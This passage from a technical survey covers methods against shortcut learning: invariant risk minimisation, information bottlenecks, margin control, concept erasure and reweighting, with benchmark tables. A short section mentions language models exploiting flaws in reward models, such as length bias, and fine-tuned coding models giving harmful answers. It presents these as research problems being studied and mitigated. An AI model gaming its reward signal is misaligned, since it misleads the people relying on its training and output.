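| ERM with a bottleneck | 50.2% | 71.8% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| IRM with a bottleneck | 67.7% | 71.8% |
| ERM on images with scrambled colours | 70.4% | 99.0% |

When the digit was partially informative, IRM gained 50 points over ERM, and the bottleneck brought accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. When the digit was fully informative, the bottleneck gained 11 points and IRM gained about one, which is within the variation between runs. No method came near the 99% that a network reaches when colour is useless from the start.

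To find out which case applies, a developer can hold the determinant fixed and check whether the proxy still predicts the label. Colour still predicts the label in the original coloured MNIST, but not in the exact version. For the CelebA portraits, people would have to carefully judge the hair colour in a sample again, then compare the original labels of women and men whose hair is the same colour.

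### Keeping as little of the input as possible

The information bottleneck is a preference for representations that compress the input as far as possible while still predicting the label. The usual measure of compression is $I(X; \Phi(X))$, the mutual information between the input and its representation. If $\Phi$ is a fixed function of the input, this equals the entropy $H(\Phi(X))$, the average number of bits needed to record the representation's value. In that case, the method picks the representation with the least entropy among those that predict well enough.

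In the example with two binary features, A always equals the label and B agrees with A 90% of the time. Recording A takes 1 bit. Recording B as well takes another 0.47 bits, because the record must also show whether B agrees with A.

| Features kept | Entropy | Errors of the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0% |
| B | 1 bit | 10% |
| A and B | 1.47 bits | 0% |

If the method allows no errors, it keeps only A. So a preference for simplicity selects the determinant here, even without a record of which environment each example came from.

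The bottleneck also excludes the rule "answer 1 when $A + 0.9B$ exceeds 0.95", which IRM's constraint accepts when the loss counts wrong answers. This rule makes no errors, but its score takes four values and needs 1.47 bits to record. The score of a rule that uses only $A$ takes two values and needs 1 bit. A model that uses only $A$ also keeps working if a new printer doubles the brightness of the ink.

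This depends on having examples where A and B conflict, and on how much error the developer tolerates. If B always agrees with A, all three choices use 1 bit and make no errors, so the bottleneck doesn't favor any of them. If B agrees with A 99% of the time and the developer tolerates 1% errors, B alone passes the test with the same number of bits as A.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers with a fully informative determinant. As in their results on ERM and IRM, they assume that the determinant leaves a gap between the classes and stays within its training range. They also assume that each proxy is a linear function of the determinant plus bounded random noise. Training with a bottleneck then finds a rule that works in every environment, even if the proxies take new values. The bottleneck removes the noise in the proxies, because keeping it adds entropy without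 reducing the error. The theorem also assumes that the tolerated error exactly equals the share of randomly wrong labels, which a developer would have to estimate.

Entropy is hard to compute for a neural network, so in practice the training method penalises the variance of the representation. A normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so reducing the variance lowers the maximum possible entropy.

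### Asking for equal margins

In the fully informative case, Puli and colleagues instead change how confident the model should be on each example. The maximum-margin solution to their linear data relies on the proxy and memorises the exceptions, and it requires very unequal margins.

Equal margins provably rule out a solution that relies on the shortcut. If there are more training examples than coordinates, at least one example is conflicting, and a linear model has exactly the same margin $b$ on every training example, then with probability 1 the model puts weight $b$ on the determinant and zero on everything else.

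In the proof, every example's margin must equal $b$, which gives more equations than there are weights. The noise values are random, so any weight on them would shift the margins by unequal amounts that nothing else could cancel. The noise weights must therefore be zero, which leaves an ordinary example with the margin $w_A + 10w_B$ and a conflicting one with $w_A - 10w_B$. These are equal only if $w_B = 0$.

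The usual loss doesn't encourage equal margins because it keeps falling as a margin grows. Puli and colleagues use four losses that fall up to some margin and rise beyond it, and call them *margin control*. One of them, which earlier researchers had introduced as *spectral decoupling*, adds a penalty on the squared output:

$$\ell(y, f) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\big) + \lambda\, f(x)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18. If a model relies on the proxy, the ordinary examples have margins above this value and the conflicting ones have margins below it, and training pushes both back towards it. Another of the losses mirrors the usual loss around a chosen margin $u$, so margins of $u + 1$ and $u - 1$ give the same loss.

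In the example with two binary features, spectral decoupling and the variance penalty turn out to be the same. If the features are coded as ±1 and the classes are equally common, the model's average output is zero, so its variance is the average of $f(x)^2$. With the exponential loss, an example with margin $m$ then contributes

$$e^{-m} + \gamma m^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. This is lowest where $m e^m = 1/(2\gamma)$, which is about 0.52 for $\gamma = 0.58$. Both kinds of example can reach that margin only if the weight on B is zero.

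The penalty also removes the leftover weight on B much faster than ERM does. For $\gamma = 0.58$, a theorem of Ahuja and colleagues implies that the ratio of B's weight to A's falls below 0.1% by about $t = 2{,}600$, where $t$ is again the learning rate times the number of steps. Under ERM, the ratio is still at least 9% at that point.

The two methods differ more in deep networks. On the coloured digits, Ahuja and colleagues found that the variance penalty worked much better when applied to the layer before the output than to the output itself.

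An ordinary penalty on large weights doesn't replace margin control. When Puli and colleagues added one to ERM on an 800-coordinate version of their linear data, test accuracy reached only about 50%, and stronger penalties made it worse. They suggest that a model that must keep its weights small gets more from the proxy, which has ten times the scale. All the margin-control losses they ran on the linear data improved on ERM, and spectral decoupling reached 100% test accuracy.

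### Results with and without group labels

For real data, they used the pictures of land birds and water birds, CelebA, and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where the proxy is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. They compared margin control with two methods that train two models in turn. *Just Train Twice* trains an ordinary model, treats the examples it gets wrong as the conflicting ones, and gives them more weight when training the second model. *Correct-n-Contrast* also guesses the groups from an ordinary model, then trains the second model to represent examples with the same label similarly across the guessed groups.

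The table shows worst-group accuracy. The first figure in each pair comes from choosing the training settings using group labels on held-out data, and the second from choosing them by average accuracy over the classes, without group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Birds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
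| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Mirrored loss | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

When group labels were available for tuning, margin control clearly did best only on the bird dataset. Without them, it did best on all three datasets, and Just Train Twice did worse than ERM on two. Small differences are unreliable because each figure averages only two runs, and the ERM figure for CelebA varied by more than nine points.

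Tuning without group labels is reasonable here because the determinant is fully informative. A rule that uses only the determinant has the best possible accuracy on held-out data, so choosing the most accurate model doesn't favour the shortcut. Margin control takes no longer than ERM, at about 20 minutes per pass through CelebA, compared with about 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

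### When the determinant varies within a class

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that large margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning, so controlling them may not be enough to prevent it. They prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the boundary it would learn with squared error, and that the squared-error boundary can also depend on a shortcut.

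Their data consist of clusters, for instance one for water birds on water and another for water birds on land. When the cluster centres are perpendicular and all the clusters have the same spread $\sigma^2$, the squared-error solution gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\mu_k$ is its centre. Suppose that each of the two ordinary clusters holds 45% of the examples, each of the two conflicting clusters holds 5%, and every centre has length 1.

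| Spread $\sigma^2$ | Weight for an ordinary cluster | Weight for a conflicting cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The sizes of the clusters matter only when the clusters have spread. The large clusters, in which the proxy agrees with the label, then dominate.

This is compatible with the theorem about equal margins. In the data that Puli and colleagues built, the determinant is the label itself, with no spread, so a model can fit every label perfectly without the proxy. Birds vary in size and pose, and a linear model may be unable to give them all the same margin. In a small experiment by Lim and colleagues with four clusters, a penalty strength of 1.0 already gave the squared-error boundary, so it is risky to assume that a stronger penalty is safer. Lim and colleagues' theory covers only linear networks, though, and the gains on photographs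 suggest that a moderate penalty still helps in practice.

### When the proxy is the better predictor

Favoring low-entropy features selects the wrong one if the determinant is only partially informative and takes more bits to record than the proxy. Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two genuine features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive-or, flipped at random in 25% of cases. A proxy matches this final label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other.

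| Features kept | Entropy | Best accuracy, first environment | Best accuracy, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 2 bits | 75% | 75% |
| Proxy | 1 bit | 90% | 80% |
| All three | about 2.9 bits | 90% | 80% |

The proxy takes half as many bits as the determinant and predicts the label better in both environments, so the bottleneck keeps the proxy. A network could compress the determinant to 1 bit by keeping only the exclusive-or, but the proxy would then have the same entropy and still predict the label more accurately.

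Margin control doesn't help either. Training with a strong penalty approaches the squared-error solution. With the exclusive-or and the proxy coded as ±1 and the two environments pooled equally, that solution puts a weight of 0.29 on the exclusive-or and 0.60 on the proxy, so it follows the proxy whenever the two disagree. Equal margins are also impossible without memorisation, since a rule based on the determinant gets a quarter of the training labels wrong.

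IRM's constraint allows the model to use the determinant but not the proxy, because only the proxy's forecasts differ between the two environments. As with coloured MNIST, this works only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities.

Some datasets require both the constraint and the bottleneck. Suppose that a genuine feature $X$ determines the label apart from random flips, one proxy copies $X$ with some errors, and another copies the label after the flips, also with some errors. The copy of the label carries information about the flips, so a forecast that uses it changes between environments and violates the constraint. The copy of $X$ adds no information once the model has $X$, so a model that uses both $X$ and its copy satisfies the constraint, and only the bottleneck penalizes using the copy.

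### What the combined objective guarantees

Ahuja and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the least entropy among those that predict well enough and satisfy the constraint:

$$\min_{w,\,\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} h^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le r^{\mathrm{th}}, \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

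Here $h^e$ is the entropy of the model's output in environment $e$ and $r^{\mathrm{th}}$ is the tolerated average risk. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) similarly proposes keeping the invariant features that contain the least information about the input.

When the determinant is fully informative, the combined objective has the same guarantee as the bottleneck alone, under the same assumptions. When it is partially informative, the main theorem covers linear regression. The theorem requires as many and as varied training environments as the one for plain IRM, and a proxy that correlates with the label noise in at least one of them. The tolerated risk must be above the variance of that noise and at most the variance of the label. Under these conditions, the combined objective and plain IRM succeed, while ERM fails with or without a bottleneck. An extension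 covers linear classification, provided that the determinant stays within its training range.

Only the combined objective has a guarantee in both cases, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it to a developer who can't tell which case applies. This is sound advice if the problem fits the theorems, which assume linear models and features that a linear transformation can separate. Photographs don't directly provide such features.

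In training, they replace the constraint and the entropy with penalties:

$$\sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ERM with a bottleneck, and setting $\gamma$ to zero gives IRM, so a developer who uses both penalties has two strengths to tune.

### Failure with six environments

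This tuning seems to be a weak point. Ahuja and colleagues tested all four methods on small artificial problems with linear models. One problem imitates cows and camels. Some coordinates represent the animal, which determines the label. Others represent the background, which matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the first three environments. The background coordinates have 100 times the scale of the animal coordinates. In another problem, the determinant is partially informative and the proxies point in a different random direction in each environment. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

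| Problem | Environments | ERM | IRM | Bottleneck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels (fully informative) | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cows and camels (fully informative) | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Random proxies (partially informative) | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Random proxies (partially informative) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

With three environments, the combined method made no errors on the cows-and-camels problem. With six, it was wrong 43% of the time, almost as often as IRM alone, while the bottleneck alone was wrong 2% of the time. The theorem gives no reason to expect more environments to hurt, so the more likely cause is the search for settings, which tried 20 random combinations and evaluated them on data from the training environments. If the search chose a strong invariance penalty and a weak bottleneck, the combined method would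 perform much like IRM alone.

The combined method also did worse than the bottleneck alone on two sets of photographs that Ahuja and colleagues class as fully informative. For animals photographed by automatic cameras, accuracy at a new location was 56.4% with the bottleneck alone, 54.1% with the combined method and 49.8% with ERM, though these differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. For objects on coloured backgrounds, the accuracies were 31.7%, 25.1% and 22.7%, in the same order. So a developer with good reason to think the determinant is fully informative should probably leave out the invariance penalty.

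When the determinant only partly predicts the label, tuning is a more basic problem. The figures for the original coloured MNIST at the start of this comparison come from settings chosen on images from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues chose the settings on images from the training environments, no method scored above 20%. The ink predicts the labels of those images better than the digit does, so choosing the most accurate model means choosing one that relies on the shortcut. A developer therefore needs at least a small labelled sample from an environment where the shortcut has a different relation to the label. In the exact version of coloured MNIST, both ways of choosing the settings gave similar results.

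### Proxies that separate the training labels perfectly

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe two cases where even the ideal combined objective, perfectly tuned, selects the shortcut. In one, the determinant takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and its sign fixes the label. The shortcut is −1 or 1 in one training environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label. Recording the determinant takes about 2.6 bits, while recording the shortcut takes 1 bit. A rule based on the shortcut's sign makes no errors in either environment, so it satisfies the constraint with less entropy. In a new environment where the shortcut's sign is reversed, the rule gets every answer wrong.

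In the other case, the proxy is always −2 in one environment and always 2 in the other. The determinant equals the proxy plus or minus 1, so its sign, and therefore the label, never changes within an environment. This is like collecting all the healthy patients at one hospital and all the sick ones at another. The proxy has zero entropy within each environment, so the objective leads to a rule based on it. In a third environment, where the proxy is 1 and the determinant is −1 or 3, that rule is wrong half the time.

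Neither case contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the proxy is a noisy function of the determinant. In these cases, the proxy follows the label directly or the determinant follows the proxy. The proxy never points to the wrong label in training, so the data contain no evidence that it is unreliable. Deng and Jia's remedy adds *counterfactual supervision*, meaning information about what the label would be if a feature changed. Their method can work with data from a single environment, but it needs a source of counterfactual labels, such as people who label edited inputs.

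### Tests on larger models

Recent work has applied the bottleneck to language models. Developers often train a *reward model* on pairs of answers that people have ranked, then use its scores to train a language model. The reward model can pick up proxies such as the length of an answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds a bottleneck that keeps information about the recorded preference and discards the rest of the input. In tests on four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited flaws in the reward model were outliers in the compressed representation. GPT-4 judged that training with the bottleneck gave better answers than training with a standard reward model.

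But whether a bottleneck removes length depends on whether length still helps to predict annotators' choices once the model has measured quality. If annotators simply prefer better answers, and better answers tend to be longer, length adds no information and the bottleneck can drop it. If annotators sometimes choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, length does help, and the bottleneck will tend to keep it. GPT-4's verdicts don't settle the question, because a judge that also favours long answers would not penalise the bias.

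*Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses the same principle to reduce memorisation when a 7-billion-parameter model learns to write code from a small specialised dataset. This task is closer to the fully informative case, since the details of a particular training example should not help solve a new problem.

Invariance methods have made less progress with language models. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) notes that these methods were designed mainly to classify images or tables, and that none of the earlier ones it reviews had been adapted to generating text with LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only small added matrices. There is therefore little evidence of how well the method that theory recommends works on language tasks with partially informative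 determinants.

Another approach is to find the proxy inside the model during fine-tuning. Language models that learn to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as shortcut learning, where the shortcut is a hidden trait that accompanies the coding task. Its method identifies the trait without labels and removes the part of each training step that would make the model rely on it. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the gain in coding performance. That suggests the trait and the coding skill were largely separate inside the model, which may not be true of other proxies.

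For medical images, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) suggests correcting the model's probabilities rather than its features. The task is again to detect a collapsed lung, with the drain as the proxy. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.23 on test images where drain and disease were misaligned, so it usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones. The paper attributes this to ERM learning how common the disease is in each group. If 80% of the training patients with a drain were ill and 10% of those without one, a drain alone would raise the log-odds of disease by about 3.6. Subtracting each group's log-odds of disease in the training data removes this effect, although this simple form requires knowing which patients have a drain. On one of the datasets, ERM with recalibrated outputs did better than every other method, including one that used boxes drawn around the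 relevant part of each image. Large pretrained models with frozen weights did better overall than the networks trained for the task, and recalibration improved them further.

Careful tuning of ERM can also matter more than the choice of method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods for reducing performance gaps between groups of people, on seven datasets for image-only models and on further tests for models that also handle text. Well-tuned ERM often matched or beat the specialised methods, and no method was best on every dataset. Random changes to the training images, a standard technique not designed to reduce bias, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. A developer who tries a bottleneck or margin control should therefore tune ERM with the same search over settings before crediting the new method with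 a gain.

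## When a penalty removes the true feature

A method that removes a shortcut has to find it first. Some methods use human labels for the feature. Others use a probe inside the network, the order in which the network learns features, or an extra term in the loss. If any of these picks out the feature that determines the label, or something that feature depends on, removing it makes the model worse at its task.

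Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, describe the cost with a simple formula. Let $\phi$ be how much the model relies on the unwanted feature, from 0 to 1, and let $K$ be how much the task depends on that feature. The error that comes from lacking the feature is then

$$\varepsilon = K(1-\phi).$$

Complete removal sets $\phi$ to 0 and leaves an error of $K$. For the red 3s and green 7s, $K$ is zero if the task is to name the digit, so removing colour adds no error. If the task is to name the colour, $K$ is at its maximum. The training data alone may not be enough to determine $K$.

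### Erasing a feature that the task needs

One way to remove a feature is to erase it from the network's *representation*, the list of numbers that the final classifier receives. In *iterative null-space projection*, a developer trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the representation. The probe's weights define a direction, and the method subtracts each representation's component along that direction, so the probe can no longer predict the feature. A new probe may still predict it using another direction, so the developer repeats the procedure until no probe succeeds.

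Joshi, Pan and He tried this in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* on a RoBERTa-large model trained on MNLI's sentence pairs. They tested word overlap, which is often necessary for the label, and the artificial pair of exclamation marks, which never is. They first balanced the training data so that the feature they planned to erase had no correlation with the label. After about 300 steps of erasing word overlap, the probe could no longer detect it reliably, and task accuracy fell sharply on the hardest pairs, such as those with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow. Overall accuracy fell less. Erasing the exclamation marks hardly affected the task.

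They explain the difference through *composite features*. "Not" affects the label only in combination with other words, so a useful representation contains combinations such as "not good". These combinations also reveal that "not" is present, so removing every trace of "not" removes them too. A model that cannot detect "not" has to treat "good" and "not good" alike, and "bad" and "not bad" alike, although the labels in each pair are opposite. It can therefore get only two of the four right.

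Erasing "not" with a linear method doesn't have to erase "not good", since a network could store "not good" along a direction that a probe for "not" doesn't use. The experiment suggests that RoBERTa doesn't keep them so separate. But erasing a yes-or-no feature removes one direction per step, so 300 steps remove nearly a third of the model's 1,024 dimensions. Some of the damage may come from removing so many dimensions, especially since word overlap was harder to erase than the exclamation marks.

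The same distinction affects how to check a model after training. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a probe could extract each feature, using the factor by which the model's representation shortens a description of the feature's values. For word overlap, the factor was 3.5 after ordinary training and between 3.6 and 4.2 after three methods that weaken the feature's link to the label. For the exclamation marks, it fell from 47.6 to 10.2 when they balanced the data by discarding examples, but the other two methods changed it little. A developer who finds word overlap in a debiased model might conclude that the method failed and erase the feature, even though the model needs it.

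### Why a probe also finds the task's features

Erasing a feature that only accompanies the label can also damage the feature that determines it, because the probe used to locate the unwanted feature may find the wrong direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, for a setting that should favour the probe. The feature to erase (the "concept") and the features for the main task occupy separate coordinates, and the concept's own coordinates predict it perfectly.

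Suppose a network predicts people's professions from text, and a developer wants to erase gender. Each person has a gender coordinate $g$ and a profession coordinate $m$, which is 1 or −1. The value of $g$ is 1 or −1 when the text has faint gender clues, and 3 or −3 when the clues are clear. In the faint texts, $m$ happens to always have the same sign as $g$, but in the clear texts the signs sometimes differ.

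A probe that uses only $g$ needs a weight of 1 to give the faint texts a margin of 1. A probe with weights of 0.5 on both coordinates has margins of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on the faint texts, 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 on the matching clear texts and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on the mismatched clear texts. Its weight vector has a squared length of 0.5 instead of 1, so this probe is the maximum-margin solution. Using profession shortens the weight vector without making the probe more accurate, as the proxy did in the linear data that Puli and colleagues built.

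The general lemma concerns the examples closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept. If the task's features can separate the concept's two classes among those examples, the maximum-margin probe gives the task's features some weight. This is because moving a little weight to them raises the margin of every closest example, and the other examples are far enough from the boundary that a small shift doesn't make them the closest.

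Erasing this probe's direction replaces the profession coordinate with $(m-g)/2$. The table shows the effect on people whose profession coordinate was 1, if the classifier that predicts profession from the sign of that coordinate is left unchanged.

| Gender coordinate | Profession coordinate before | Profession coordinate after | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Undecided |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | Wrong |
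| −3 | 1 | 2 | Right |

The classifier ignored gender and was always right before the erasure, but now its answer depends on gender. Kumar and colleagues prove that later steps cannot undo this mixing and that each step along a new direction shrinks the representation further, possibly until nothing remains.

Their theorems assume a fixed representation and a maximum-margin probe, so they also ran experiments without those restrictions. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers could not learn to use it and erasing it should have left them unchanged. On MultiNLI (MNLI), where the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and label were correlated in the data used for erasure. On two collections of tweets, with gender and race as the concepts, accuracy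 fell below 60%.

Stopping erasure early did not solve the problem. They tested this on artificial sentences where they could edit the concept directly and where the concept matched the label in 80% of examples. When they erased only until task accuracy began to drop, changing the concept shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure.

These results undermine a popular test that treats a drop in accuracy after erasing a feature as evidence that the network used it, because clean classifiers show the same drop. Joshi and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by first removing the correlation between feature and label, which makes their result on word overlap more convincing.

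Adversarial methods, which train the network and the probe together and favour representations on which the probe fails, have a related weakness. If the concept matches the label in 80% of examples, a probe can guess the concept 80% of the time from a representation that contains only the determinant. A developer who keeps strengthening the penalty until the probe is right only half the time is therefore pushing the network to discard the determinant.

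To measure the outcome, Kumar and colleagues propose a *spuriousness score*. Let $\mathrm{Acc}^f$ be the accuracy of the treated classifier $f$ on the examples that go against the correlation, and $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples:

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}^f}{\mathrm{Acc}^*}\,\right|.$$

If the clean classifier is right on 80% of the examples where the proxy misleads and the treated one on 60%, the score is 0.25. A score of zero means that the two do equally well. A high score can mean either that the treated classifier follows the proxy or that it has lost the determinant. Accuracy on ordinary examples separates the two cases, because it stays high in the first and falls in the second. The clean baseline also makes sense only for a pure proxy. A classifier trained on sentences without "not" has had no chance to learn negation, so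 it is a poor standard for a model that has to handle it.

### Erasing only part of a direction

The right amount of erasure can differ between models with the same kind of bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which version each of five reward models preferred. A well-calibrated reward model prefers high confidence on questions it can judge correctly and lower confidence on the rest.

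They then subtracted a multiple of the representation's component along the directions that encode stated confidence. The table shows the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness for three of the five models.

| Reward model | No erasure | Half | Full | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
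| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full erasure doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, which had started with the lowest value of the three models, and cut it by more than half for the other two. Fein and colleagues expected something like this, since the confidence directions in a calibrated model carry information about correctness. A developer who had tested full erasure only on Skywork-Qwen-8B would have had no reason to expect it to harm other models.

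### A sieve for early features

Some methods need no label for the proxy and suppress whatever the network learns easily. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) attaches a small auxiliary network to a middle layer of the main one, then alternates between two training steps.

1. The main network trains as usual. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the features that the middle layer already contains, and its errors do not affect the main network.
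2. At regular intervals, every 10 to 90 batches, the auxiliary network's weights stay fixed while the layers below it change, so that its prediction moves towards equal probability for every class.

The second step erases the features the auxiliary network was using, so the higher layers have to find others. Attaching the auxiliary network at a different layer, or making it deeper, changes how complex the erased features can be.

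These steps don't distinguish a proxy from a feature that determines the label. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that the simple feature may be the best predictor in some datasets. As a safeguard, they choose the suppression strength and other settings by accuracy on validation data. They reason that the method should do at least as well as ordinary training because the search includes the option of no suppression.

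The published search varies the weight on the erasing step from 0.1 to 100, so it doesn't include zero. A weight of 0.1 is probably close to harmless, since the weight on the main loss is fixed at 10, but zero would be easy to add.

The choice of validation data matters much more. In one experiment, Tiwari and Shenoy used coloured digits and collages of a digit and a vehicle, where a simple feature and a complex one each predicted the training labels perfectly. They made one validation set in which only the simple feature was informative and another in which only the complex one was. The table shows the accuracy of the networks selected with each validation set.

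| Data | Feature that the validation set favours | Accuracy with simple feature randomised | Accuracy with complex feature randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digit (complex) | 99.5% | 58.1% |
| Coloured digits | Colour (simple) | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Collages | Vehicle (complex) | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| Collages | Digit (simple) | 47.2% | 99.8% |

On the coloured digits, the sieve kept whichever feature the researchers wanted, given the right validation set. On the collages, it removed the digit but made the model only slightly better at using the vehicle. Ordinary training scored 58.1% with the digit randomised and 100% with the vehicle randomised. The sieve scored about four points higher on the first test and 51 points lower on the second.

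The search can't distinguish the determinant from the proxy unless the validation data contain examples where the two conflict. If the simple feature is the determinant, the search may select a strong penalty that makes the network use a complicated proxy instead. A few conflicting examples may not be enough. If they make up 1% of the validation data, a network that uses the proxy scores only one percentage point below one that uses the determinant, and random variation between runs can hide that difference.

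The sieve did improve results on photographs. BAR (Biased Activity Recognition) is a collection of pictures of people doing six activities, such as climbing, with typical backgrounds in training and unusual ones in the test. When the validation images came from the training data, with no conflicting examples, the sieve reached 65.8% on the test images, against 35.3% for ordinary training. With a fifth of the test images as validation data, it reached 72.1%, against 51.9%. The easy feature in BAR is the proxy, so suppressing it helps even without validation data that could reveal this. The same default would do harm on a task where the easy feature is the determinant.

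On CelebA, accuracy on conflicting portraits rose from 52.5% to 88.0% with the sieve, even though hair colour is a simple feature to a person. Gender was easier to decode than hair colour in the ordinary network, so the sieve suppressed gender, the shortcut. People's sense of which feature is simple is therefore a poor guide to what such a method will remove. The CelebA settings were chosen using accuracy averaged over groups defined by hair colour and gender, which gives rare groups the same weight as common ones but requires gender labels for the validation set.

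### Treating the first model's errors as exceptions

Two-stage methods such as Just Train Twice work if the first model has learned the proxy and little else, so that its errors are the examples where the proxy conflicts with the label.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested that condition with data whose complexity they could control. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s. In a *parity* task, the feature is the product of several of these values, and a network typically makes no visible progress until it suddenly learns the whole product. In a *staircase* task, the feature is the sign of a sum such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, and the network learns one term after another. The determinant fixes the label, and the proxy is a similar function of other values that agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases.

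When the proxy was a much simpler parity than the determinant, the network learned it first, and two-stage methods found the conflicting examples well. Learning the proxy also delays learning the determinant, because once the network has fitted the proxy, the gradient towards the determinant is only $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without the correlation, or 36% at $\lambda = 0.9$.

The staircase task was different, because the network learned parts of both features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues scored each guessed set of conflicting examples by dividing the number of examples it shared with the true set by the number in either set. On a hard staircase, the score stayed below 0.5 no matter when they stopped training the first model. The same happened on collages where a cat or dog determined the label and a car or truck was the proxy. When the second round used the best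 guess from any stopping time, accuracy on the worst group was 42% for the staircase and 53% for the collages.

They also compared four debiasing methods with ordinary training. They report the correlation between the model's answers and the feature that determines the label. These correlations convert to the following accuracies on data where the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

| Training | Hard staircase | Cats and dogs with vehicles |
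|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on data without the correlation | 88% | 85% |
| Ordinary, on data with the correlation | 78% | 69% |
| Four debiasing methods | 35% to 64% | 39% to 58% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 81% | 78% |

All four methods did worse than no debiasing, and the worst was below chance on both datasets. A likely reason is that the first model had learned part of the feature that determines the label, so its errors included examples on which that part is misleading. Suppose that part gives the right label 75% of the time, and the second round gives each error six times the usual weight. The errors then have a total weight of 1.5 against 0.75 for the rest. By weight, that part gives the wrong label two thirds of the time, so training pushes the model to predict the opposite of what it indicates.

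Random labelling mistakes cause similar trouble when the network learns the whole determinant first, because its remaining errors are then mostly mislabelled examples. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, giving those errors a weight of ten is enough for the wrong labels to outweigh the right ones. That rate is plausible, given how often people disagreed about blond hair in the CelebA portraits.

The last row of the table describes a gentler remedy that keeps the features and relearns only how to combine them. Qiu and colleagues found that different parts of the network had learned the determinant and the proxy, and that retraining the last layer on balanced data shrank the weights on the proxy's part almost to zero. But this requires knowing the proxy, or at least being able to collect balanced data.

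### When noise competes with the determinant

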